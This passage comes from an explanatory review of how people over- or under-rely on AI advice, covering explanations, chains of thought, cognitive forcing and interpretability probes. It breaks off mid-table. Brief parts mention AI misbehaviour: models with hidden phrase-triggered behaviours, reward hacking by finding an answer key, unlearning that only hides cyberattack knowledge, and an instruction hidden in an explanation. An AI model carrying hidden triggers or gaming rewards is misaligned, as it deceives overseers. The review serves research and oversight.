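| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, more experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced gave the wrong rating more than half the time. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast-cancer assessments, found a much stronger effect of training. More advanced trainees had less than a tenth of the odds of being misled that less advanced trainees had, but only 20 trainees took part.

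Experts also often have information that the model lacks, like the officer who has read the note about the better-paid job. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* tested whether radiologists still use such information when they have a model's advice. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without the patient's clinical history, which the model didn't have, and with and without the model's predictions. Without the predictions, the history helped most in the cases where it was most informative, but the radiologists did worse in those cases when they had the predictions.

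Some of this is reasonable, because the history should count for less when a model gets more information from the image, just as the note about the job should count for less when the bank buys a better model. But the actual reduction was about 2.6 times as large as the researchers calculated it should be, and only the most skilled radiologists avoided the problem. So an officer who has the note and knows what it means may still give it too little weight after seeing a score of 38.

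People still need expertise in a task when a model explains its predictions. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024), 200 participants worked out people's professions from short biographies, with a model's prediction shown above each one. For about half the participants, the words that had influenced the prediction were also highlighted. Zhang and colleagues measured a biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it without the model. On easy biographies, the highlights made participants less likely to accept wrong predictions. This benefit shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones the highlights may have made participants more likely to accept wrong predictions.

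The result with mazes seems to be the opposite because even a long route is easy to check. A biography is hard to classify when several professions fit it, and highlighting a few words doesn't show which one is right. Most difficult decisions in medicine and lending are more like the biographies. In an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin, which Zhang and colleagues mention, showing how much each fact contributed to the model's prediction helped people rely on the model appropriately only in the task they knew more about.

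### Overriding the camera in snow

Someone who can't judge each recommendation on its merits can still know when to be suspicious. One example, from Fok and Weld, is photographers who override automatic exposure in snow. A camera on automatic measures the light and sets an exposure that suits an average scene. Snow is much brighter than that, so the camera lets in too little light and the snow comes out grey unless the photographer turns up the exposure.

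Someone who has taken a few grey pictures of snow, or read a tip in a magazine, can fix the problem without knowing how the camera measures light. They know that snow makes the picture too dark and roughly how much to brighten it, and they can see the snow before they take the picture. A photographer who understands light meters will do no better in snow, but will have an advantage on a white beach, where the same problem occurs.

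A similar tip for the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study might have been "this model overestimates pneumonia in patients over 80". They could have applied it without a heatmap, because they already knew each patient's age. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) calls such statements *behaviour descriptions*. Developers test how well a model does on different groups of cases, then tell users what they found.

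Rieger and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that explaining an AI's weaknesses to people helps. In their study, it improved how well people and the AI performed together in a dynamic control task, where a person has to keep managing a changing situation. That differs from judging one recommendation after another, so the benefit may not be the same for a loan officer.

Warnings can also be about a single case. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) followed up the Pakistani trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The 72 doctors, again with training in AI, could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy rating supplied by three other language models. Doctors who saw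 the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Nobody told these doctors how ChatGPT had reached its answers. The traffic light worked more like a second opinion from the models behind it. If those models tend to miss the same errors as ChatGPT, the light will be green when it should be red. The researchers also tested the two kinds of information together, so the trial can't show whether the general accuracy figure helped.

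### Patterns that people can learn

Some failure patterns are much easier to learn than others. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use the term *error boundary* for the line between the cases a model gets right and the cases it gets wrong. They studied two properties of the boundary and one of the task, which the bank's model can illustrate:

- **Parsimony** is how simply one can describe the boundary. "It fails with self-employed applicants" is easy to remember. "It fails with self-employed applicants under 30 and with homeowners who have made exactly two late payments" is not.
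- **Stochasticity** is how random the errors are. If the model is wrong about every self-employed applicant, the officer can simply do the opposite of what it recommends. If it is wrong about half of them, he knows that he should distrust it but not what the right answer is.
- **Dimensionality** is how many facts describe each case. With three facts, an officer may soon notice which one goes with mistakes. With fifty, he has far more possible patterns to consider.

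In experiments, people learned more accurately when the AI failed if its errors were consistent, there were few facts to consider, and a simple rule separated the cases it got right from those it got wrong. They also made better decisions under these conditions. A bank could therefore do better with a less accurate model if the officer using it knows where it fails.

Suppose that 40 of every 100 applicants are self-employed. The model is right about all of the other 60 but only 20 of the self-employed, so it gets 80 applications right. The officer alone is right about 26 of the 40 self-employed applicants. If he decides those cases himself and follows the model on the rest, the bank gets 60 + 26 = 86 right.

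Now the bank installs a more accurate model, which is right 85% of the time whether or not the applicant is self-employed. If the officer keeps to his old habit, the bank gets 0.85 × 60 + 26 = 77 decisions right in every hundred, nine fewer than before. If he realises that the pattern has gone and accepts every recommendation, it gets 85 right, still one fewer than before. A developer who looked only at the model's accuracy would have expected an improvement.

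Real models' errors rarely follow such clear patterns, and researchers don't yet know much about how people handle less regular ones. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few studies have compared different patterns of error.

### Learning from outcomes

Most participants in experiments on AI advice never find out whether they were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger and colleagues reviewed the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. Only ten had any conditions in which people found out the correct answers. A typical study lasted one session, with 30 decisions and no practice.

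The table gives Berger and colleagues' estimates of how well a person and an AI did together, compared with whichever did better alone. The unit is again roughly one standard deviation. The brackets give 95% credible intervals, which probably contain the true values.

| | People learned the outcomes | People didn't learn the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **All studies** | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
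| **Studies with explanations** | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

When people saw explanations but never learned the outcomes, they and the AI clearly did worse together than the better of the two alone. When people had both explanations and outcomes, the estimate is positive, but its interval includes zero and it is based on only 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations without outcomes. In studies without explanations, learning the outcomes made no clear difference.

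This makes sense if people need to know outcomes to judge how useful an explanation is. Someone who sees that a model relied on the word "Chicago", and then learns that the review was fake, can start to trust that clue. Without the outcome, they can only judge the clue by how sensible it looks.

But the evidence is only correlational, because no study in the set randomly assigned some people to see outcomes and others not to. The studies that revealed outcomes may have differed in other ways, for example by using tasks that suited people better. Berger and colleagues still found the pattern after adjusting for other features of the studies, but they could adjust only for features that someone had recorded. Explanations also don't always help people who see outcomes. In the 2021 experiments on beer and book reviews, people had both, and the explanations brought no significant gain.

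People can learn a lot about a model without knowing what is inside it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced players formed teams with AI systems in trivia tournaments. The players knew the systems only by nicknames such as "Magicarp". On some questions, an AI teammate could answer on its own unless the team had muted it, and a wrong answer could cost the team points.

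Players heard the correct answers as they played and used them to decide when to mute the AI systems. They muted systems that had recently done badly, and muted more often on topics such as music and spatial reasoning, where the systems were weak. Eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have by never muting. But 73% of the decisions to mute came later than was ideal, often after the AI had lost points. On other questions, where the players had the final say, their error rate fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. Gor and colleagues attribute this to practice, though they had no comparison group that went without practice.

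Trivia players find out within seconds whether an answer is right, but a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a recommendation was right, and by then the bank may have replaced the model. Since refused applicants never get the chance to repay, the officer won't find out if the model overestimates the risk of lending to self-employed people.

Even when outcomes arrive on time, they can be too noisy for the officer to learn much from them. Suppose he wants to know whether the model is right about 80% of self-employed applicants or only 60%, and he sees how ten of their loans turned out. A model that is right 80% of the time will get six or fewer of the ten right about one time in eight, and one that is right 60% of the time will get eight or more right about one time in six. He could easily draw the wrong conclusion. The bank could work out the answer from its thousands of past loans,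 which is a good reason to tell officers where the model tends to fail instead of leaving them to discover it.

### People who overrate themselves

Even a user who knows exactly how often a model is right needs to know whether they would do better themselves. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) studied this in *Knowing About Knowing*, in which 249 people answered multiple-choice logic questions with an AI's advice. They focused on the *Dunning–Kruger effect*, the tendency of people who are bad at something to overestimate how good they are. Participants who overrated themselves relied on the AI significantly less than others did, so they missed good advice.

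Some participants also saw explanations of the AI's advice. The explanations didn't improve their judgement of their own ability or help them rely on the AI more appropriately.

He and colleagues also tried a tutorial. People answered some questions, then saw the correct answers. For each mistake, they also read why the correct answer was right and why theirs was wrong. The tutorial helped people judge their own ability more accurately, and those who had overrated themselves went on to rely on the AI more appropriately. But those who had underrated themselves did significantly worse afterward, even though their self-assessments had also improved. Across all participants, the improvement in reliance and performance was not statistically significant.

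He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have made the underraters think they were better than the AI. Suppose the loan officer is right on 70 applications in 100 but thinks he is right on 60, and the model is right on 80. Underrating himself does no harm, because he defers to the model, which is better. If he then learns that he is right on 70, he may start to overrule the model, although it is still right more often than he is. Correcting his opinion of himself helps only if he also has an accurate opinion of the model.

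Knowing one's average accuracy isn't enough to judge a particular decision, since people can be wrong about things they are usually good at. In the trivia tournaments, teams gave their own answer before seeing suggestions from two AI teammates. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time. The strongest teams were especially likely to make this mistake, which Gor and colleagues attribute to experts' overconfidence in their first answers.

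## Limits of attention, effort and resistance to persuasion

A loan officer may understand lending, know where the model tends to fail and judge his own ability correctly, yet still accept a bad recommendation because he barely looked at it. He has other files to get through, and he saw the score of 38 before forming his own view.

### The cost of reading

Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in an explanation. The people who missed it were predicting whether university students would graduate or drop out. They answered first, then saw an AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation. They took about half as long to give their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

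Skimming didn't seem to harm them much. Final answers that took less than two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds, probably because people spent longer on harder cases. It also makes sense to skip an explanation of advice you already agree with, since it is unlikely to change your decision. The habit does harm only when the person and the model make the same mistake. In the earlier example, the officer was right on 70 applications, the model was right on 80, and they agreed on ten wrong answers. If the officer reads explanations only when he disagrees with the model, he will never catch those ten.

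The maze studies showed that people check more when checking is easy, but they also have to expect to gain something from it. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026) applies a psychological theory that people look for information if they think it will help them act, make them feel better or improve their understanding. People can misjudge all three. Someone who has used an AI assistant for weeks may skip its explanations because they think they know how it works, and someone planning their finances may avoid a section on limitations because it would worry them. The paper offers no data, but it suggests why people might ignore even a short, clear explanation.

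### Advice seen first

Anchoring, which may have contributed to the mistakes in the apartment experiments, also affects experts. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathology experts' own assessments with the ones they made with an AI's advice. On average, the experts moved about halfway towards the AI's recommendation. Without time pressure, the estimated weights in the final assessment were 0.57 for the expert's own view and 0.41 for the AI's. Under time pressure, they were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

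Moving halfway toward an AI's estimate can be reasonable, because the average of two estimates is often better than either. Experts in a hurry also have some reason to trust themselves less. But hurrying seems to make people worse at noticing bad advice. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of people using AI to diagnose their own symptoms, cites an experiment in which people disagreed with wrong predictions more often when they had 25 seconds to decide instead of 10.

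### Confirmation bias

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to favour information that supports what you already believe. It could lead an officer who dislikes an application to accept an AI's recommendation to refuse it without question, but look for faults in a recommendation to approve it. According to *What's the Difference?*, earlier experiments found that people became more certain of their judgement when an AI agreed with it. That can be reasonable, since a second opinion is evidence, but how much more certain they become should depend on how reliable the AI is.

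Confirmation bias is hard to separate from simple reluctance to change an answer. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) gave some people explanations whose parts supported different conclusions. People found these useful even though they didn't improve accuracy, and the researchers suspected that readers were picking out the parts they already agreed with. If so, these readers should have changed their answers less often than people who saw other explanations, and become more confident in those answers, but the researchers found no strong evidence of this. People mostly kept their first answer, whichever explanation they saw.

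### An explanation as a sign of competence

A language model can produce reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, so detailed reasons are a poor guide to whether it is right. They are a better guide with people, because someone who can give detailed reasons usually knows more than someone who can't. Lack and colleagues cite research suggesting that an explanation can make people trust an AI even when the explanation's content is random and unrelated to the output.

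*The explanation makes sense* (2026) found that language models' explanations made people more confident when they judged bias in news articles, even when the model's label differed from the reference label. The effect was no weaker among regular news readers. Of participants' remarks, 35% agreed with the AI's reasoning and only 8% strongly disagreed.

Explanations don't always have this effect. In the fact-checking study where people could open the AI's documents, Sun reports that written reasons changed neither people's confidence nor their trust. People may have had less need to treat an explanation as a sign of the AI's competence when they could read the evidence themselves.

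### Reading too much into an explanation

People often think they understand a device until they have to explain it, which Rozenblit and Keil called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts that their participants were confident they knew how things like zips and bicycles work, but lost that confidence when asked for a detailed explanation. Chromik and colleagues similarly found that people who had seen an AI model's explanations felt they understood it, but were bad at predicting its decisions in new cases. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns that more explanatory material may therefore increase trust without improving understanding.

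Xuan and colleagues studied how such misunderstandings arise by interviewing nine people about a model that scored requests for a higher credit-card limit. Participants generally understood what an explanation showed, but when they wanted to know something it didn't show, they often made up a plausible answer without realising it. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations *leaky* because they leave out details that people need to interpret them correctly.

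Readers can draw the wrong general rules from the table of contributions in the loan example. Income contributed −10 because it was too low. A reader might conclude that a minus sign always means "too low" and advise the applicant, whose debts contributed −5, to borrow more. Another reader might see that income made the largest contribution and conclude that it always counts most. But for an applicant with average income, average debts and five late payments, income and debts would each contribute 0 and the late payments −24. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found that people draw mistaken conclusions about a whole model from an explanation of one case, and about single cases from an explanation of the whole model. An officer who misjudges the whole model from one case may look for errors in the wrong applications.

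Access to more explanations didn't reliably correct these mistakes. Xuan and colleagues tried a dashboard with several kinds of explanation and a chatbot that picked one to suit each question. They then built a chatbot that tells users why the explanation on screen can't support their conclusion before showing them one that answers their question. In a test with 316 people, it made them significantly better at recognising conclusions that an explanation didn't support. The test measured understanding of the explanations, so it doesn't show whether people would reject more wrong advice.

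### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Language models usually give reasons without being asked. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how these reasons affect readers. In the study, 308 American participants each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from "Theta", a fictional assistant whose responses came from real AI products. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

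| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. People did better than the 50% they would have got by accepting everything only when they saw sources, and adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the reduction in wrong answers accepted.

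Explanations also made people less inclined to investigate. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question if the answer had no explanation, compared with 28% if it had one.

Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a source. When Theta's answer was wrong, participants were right 37.0% of the time if they opened a source and 24.2% if they didn't. They chose whether to open sources, so some of this difference may be because more careful people opened them. People also took longer when they opened a source, about two minutes per question instead of one. Some participants distrusted any answer without sources, but this shortcut didn't help because Theta's right and wrong answers were equally likely to include sources.

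Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One began with the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. With only three such questions, differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

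### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated how likely each was to be right. The score for these estimates is the probability that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

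The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. The models therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

Other participants saw GPT-3.5 explanations of different lengths. The long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest responses gave only the answer and the model's confidence, in about nine words. People were more confident when explanations were longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word responses.

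Changing the wording helped more than adding length. Steyvers and colleagues selected people's judgements of responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal probability, such as those that began "I am not sure" when the probability was low. With these responses, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers didn't improve. Like Blake in the image-sorting example, they needed another way to find the right answer. When people in the multiple-choice experiments overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

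### Missing premises

Some mistakes in a chain of thought are much easier to notice than others. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one chain of thought about a moral situation shown in a picture and a short text. It ended with a verdict that the behaviour was acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers took sound reasoning written by GPT-4V and removed an important premise, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Some people saw reasoning with no error added. Everyone then said whether the reasoning contained an error, and rated their agreement and trust from 1 to 7.

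| Change to the reasoning | Reported an error | Agreed with the verdict | Trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Premise removed | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction added | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Detail invented | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

A missing premise is harder to notice than a contradiction or an invented detail. Readers can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by looking at the picture, but to find a missing premise they have to work out what the argument needs, which is close to constructing it from scratch. They may also supply the premise themselves without realising, as Xuan and colleagues' participants did when an explanation lacked what they wanted. The written rationale for refusing the loan applicant also lacks a premise, because it mentions her debts and late payments but leaves out her better-paid job.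 An officer who hasn't read the note could find the rationale completely convincing.

Park and colleagues found that missing premises were also the most common error in the unedited reasoning of six models that can interpret images. Models asked to look for the errors overlooked many of the missing premises too, so having a second AI check the reasoning may not solve the problem.

Confident wording such as "definitely" or "it is evident that" lowered the odds of reporting an error by about 40% compared with neutral wording, though it didn't change people's agreement or trust. People who agreed with the verdict also reported fewer errors. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that agreement makes people less critical, but noticing an error could also make people disagree. In ordinary use, readers would probably notice fewer errors than in this study, because nobody would ask them to look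 for any.

### Does a written chain of thought invite deference?

Lack and colleagues argue that a chain of thought encourages people to defer to a model by making it look like a person thinking. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence, I revise that assumption" resemble careful human reasoning, so readers can easily come to see the model as a thinker they could hand a judgement to.

Believing that a model can think isn't enough to make people defer to it, as Lack and colleagues acknowledge. People know that others can think, but they wouldn't let just anyone calculate a drug dose. To defer to a model, they also have to believe that it knows better than they do. Lack and colleagues attribute this belief partly to the term "artificial intelligence" and to years of claims that AI outperforms doctors, many of them based on weak studies. They add that people may see a model do well on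 a narrow task and assume that it is good at much broader ones. They conclude that developers should stop having models give users reasons for their outputs, although a chain of thought can make the outputs more accurate.

The argument is plausible, but Lack and colleagues present no new data, and earlier results only partly support it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* found that reasoning traces made people more likely to accept wrong answers. But a chain of thought didn't make the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' trial more likely to follow wrong advice, and explanations of law school questions helped readers reject wrong answers. Removing the reasons everywhere would take away that help, so it would be more sensible to remove them only where readers can't check them.

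### Deciding before seeing the advice

Remedies for over-reliance usually make people slower or more sceptical, which helps them tell good advice from bad only if they also get better at choosing which advice to reject.

The simplest remedy is to have people decide before they see the advice, so that it can't be their starting point. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) review earlier studies in *Towards the New XAI* and report that this reduces over-reliance on wrong recommendations. But radiologists who decided first also made less use of advice that was more accurate than their own judgement. Deciding first therefore seems to make people accept less advice overall, more than it helps them tell good advice from bad. People who saw the advice from the start also decided faster, felt more confident and found the AI more practical than those who decided first.

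### Cognitive forcing

*Cognitive forcing* means designing an interface so that people have to think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs, in which people had to decide before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or ask to see it. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave them advice with explanations and was right 75% of the time.

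When the AI was wrong, people given an ordinary recommendation with an explanation chose the wrong ingredient it suggested 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people whose interface used cognitive forcing. Cognitive forcing also raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI got 49% right on the same questions.

People answered 57% of all questions correctly with cognitive forcing and 56% without it, so it made almost no difference overall. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. Forcing made people slightly better at telling right advice from wrong, since it increased rejections of wrong advice more than rejections of right advice. But the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the small loss on right advice cancelled most of the gain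 on wrong advice.

People rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others on the full task, which also included choosing a replacement. If a bank used cognitive forcing, the officers who most need help might therefore benefit least.

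### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes *evaluative AI*, a framework in which people choose which possible answers to explore and the AI gives evidence for and against each, without having to recommend one. A loan officer, for example, would see the case for lending as well as the case for refusing.

Le and colleagues tested this with 302 people, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The evidence came from comparing houses in one price range with all the others:

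weight of evidence = log(how common the feature is in this range / how common it is outside it)

For example, if 40% of low-priced houses and 10% of other houses were over 60 years old, the ratio would be four. Its logarithm is positive, so age would count as evidence for a low price. One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the recommendation, and a third saw evidence for and against all three price ranges. The model was wrong about half of the houses.

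| What people saw | Disagreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 26% | 18% | 1.5 |
| Evidence only, recommendation hidden | 46% | 41% | 1.1 |
| Evidence on every price range | 47% | 24% | 1.9 |

Hiding the recommendation mostly lowered agreement with the model. Showing evidence on every option improved discrimination, perhaps because people could see when two price ranges had similar support. The whole task took about 18 minutes, no longer than with the ordinary recommendation. But a ratio of 1.9 would still be too low to justify overriding a model that is right 80% of the time. The evidence could also mislead people. For one house, it pointed strongly to a medium price, and everyone who saw it in a follow-up study chose medium, although the actual price was high.

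Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. The 375 participants estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income. They had 20 facts about each person and could earn up to £6 for accuracy. People in the evaluative AI group had to click to see the evidence, and 63% did so every time. Their estimates were, if anything, the least accurate of the five groups', though the differences weren't significant. They took about 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for people who saw only a recommendation, but didn't find the task more demanding.

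When asked how they had decided, people without AI mentioned about three facts on average, while those with evaluative AI mentioned fewer than two. Removing the recommendation evidently didn't stop people from relying on the AI for some of their reasoning. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results. For instance, Le and colleagues showed some evidence from the start and used six facts instead of 20.

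### Adapting to the user's trust

A warning that helps someone who trusts a model too much may harm someone who already trusts it too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) therefore asked people to rate their trust in an AI from 0 to 10 after each of 30 problems, and used the ratings to decide what to show them next. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

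When a person's trust was below 5, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer, which reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31%, depending on the task. When trust was above 8, it added reasons why its answer might be wrong, which reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. In both cases, total mistakes in reliance fell and accuracy rose, so people became better at choosing which advice to follow. The same explanations worked less well when everyone always saw them, and constant supporting explanations lowered doctors' accuracy.

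Making people wait ten seconds before accepting advice also improved their decisions when trust was high. A message saying that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low, and it was untrue because the AI was doing no additional reasoning.

These results come from small groups, with 20 doctors or 30 laypeople seeing each version. The method also takes time, because people had to rate their trust after every problem and wait 15 seconds before making their final decision when an explanation appeared. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer people's trust from their behaviour instead, but not accurately enough. People in the study also learned the right answer after each problem, which gave them something to base their trust on, but a loan officer would have to rate his trust in the bank's model years before he knew which loans had gone bad.

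## When knowledge of a model's internals does help

Knowing how a model works helps much more with judging the whole model than with judging a single recommendation. A loan officer has a few minutes for each application, but the bank's developers can spend weeks on the model before he sees any of its scores. They have to find out whether it has a fault, how to fix it, which kinds of applicants it will score wrongly, and whether the bank should use it at all.

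In the apartment experiments, for example, the researchers used the model's formula to find its weakness, but the formula didn't help participants notice the weakness.

### A mark in the corner of the scan

Suppose developers train a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospitals. Hospital A treats sicker patients, so 40% of its scans show pneumonia, compared with 10% at Hospital B. Hospital A's scanner prints a small mark in the corner of every image. The model learns to treat the mark as a sign of pneumonia, because scans with the mark are more likely to show pneumonia in the training data.

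This fact is of little use to a doctor at Hospital A reading a single scan. The mark is on all her patients' scans, so it can't help her tell which scores are wrong. She could disregard the model, as with the artefact outside the lung, but she would have to do so for every patient.

A developer who finds the shortcut can erase the mark from 1,000 old scans, run the model again and count how many outputs change. If many do, she can crop the corners and retrain the model. She can also predict mistakes that nobody has seen yet. If Hospital A starts using the scanner for routine checks on healthy people, the model will raise too many false alarms. If a third hospital with very sick patients buys the model, and its scanner prints no mark, the model will miss cases. Tests on scans from the first two hospitals would not reveal either problem, because the mark is a useful clue in those scans.

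The discovery applies to every later scan, so the investigation takes little time per scan. If it takes 200 hours and the hospitals do 20,000 scans a year, that is 36 seconds per scan in the first year, and none of it is the doctors' time. They only need the result, such as an instruction to ignore the model's scores for routine checks. The developer might have found the problem without looking inside the model, by comparing its error rates across hospitals, but only if she already had scans from a hospital where the shortcut fails.

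### Debugging, auditing and release

*Interpretability* research studies how AI models work inside. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) collects cases where this research changed what people did, some of them in debugging. For example, influence functions estimate how much each training example helped or harmed a model, and researchers have used them to find mislabeled examples. A robotics team used them to remove harmful demonstrations and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original training data.

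Examining a model's internals can help an auditor find behaviour that someone has hidden in it, such as acting normally until a secret phrase appears. Ordinary testing would find this only if the auditor happened to try the phrase. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared models' neurons (small calculating units) before and after extra training, and the differences helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Neurons were less useful for routine detection of harmful text, where they usually performed worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

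Shone and Dunlap also examined *unlearning*, which is meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so someone might be able to recover it. A developer deciding whether to release a model would want to know this, because after unlearning the model does worse on questions about the subject and so looks safer to release.

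Internals can also help with cases unlike those in the training data, where a model's past accuracy is a poor guide. Orgad et al. cite work by Huang et al. and Li et al. that used a model's internal activity to predict its errors on such cases.

### How a probe becomes a warning

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of steps called *layers*. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, has 28 layers, each of which produces a list of 3,584 numbers for every word or part of a word. These numbers are the model's *activations*, and a person would learn nothing by looking at them.

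A *probe* is a small separate program that finds a pattern in the activations. To build one that warns of wrong answers, a developer would:

1. Collect questions that the model has answered, and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Run the model on each question and record its activations at one layer.
3. Find a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high when the answer was wrong and low when it was right. This is usually done by logistic regression, the method FICO used for credit scores.
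4. Test the weights on questions that played no part in choosing them.

For a new question, software multiplies the activations by the weights, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the answer is wrong. If the probability is above some limit, the user sees a warning.

In the earlier example, a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and gets 900 right. Suppose a probe flags 60 of the 100 wrong ones and 45 of the 900 right ones. The probe is twelve times as likely to flag a wrong recommendation as a right one, which is above the break-even ratio of nine. Only 43% of the flagged recommendations are right. If the user rechecks all 105 and decides 70% of them correctly, overall accuracy rises from 90% to about 93%.

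Users can benefit from a probe without understanding anything inside the model. They only need to know how often the advice it flags has been wrong. Even the developer may not know what the probe's weights respond to, because she chose them by comparing activations with known results. The probe therefore turns information about the model's internals into something like a failure pattern, which is much easier to use.

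A probe may also learn a shortcut of its own, and a developer has to test it again whenever the model or the mix of cases changes. Orgad and colleagues also note that most interpretability methods need direct access to a model's weights and activations. A hospital that rents a closed model over the internet would have to rely on the company to build the probe.

Companies have started building such monitors. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by finding the answer key. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result.

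### Accurate signals, few corrections

If a probe can tell that a model is about to make a mistake, a natural next step is to try correcting the answer automatically. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of doing this in medical triage, which means identifying patients who need urgent help. They used 400 short cases. A doctor wrote 200, and the others were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Doctors judged that 144 cases contained a hazard, such as an overdose or a dangerous combination of drugs, and 256 did not.

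Qwen 2.5 7B recognised 65 of the 144 hazards (45%), and Steerling-8B, a model built to be easier to interpret, recognised 51 (35%). But a probe on one of Qwen's later layers scored a randomly chosen hazardous case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 98.2% of the time.

The researchers then changed the models' internal activity as they answered:

- **Concept steering:** Steerling's calculation passes through 33,732 named medical concepts, and the researchers reset the ones linked to the hazard.
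- **Sparse autoencoder:** a second network broke Qwen's activations down into simpler patterns. It found 3,695 associated with hazards, and the researchers fixed the top 20 at the levels typical of hazards that Qwen had caught.
- **Activation patching:** they pushed Qwen's activations away from the average for hazards it had missed and towards the average for hazards it had caught.
- **Truthfulness vector:** they made much the same change one layer later, and also tried it at a greater strength.

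The table shows the best result for the main version of each method. The concept steering figures cover only the cases the doctor wrote.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
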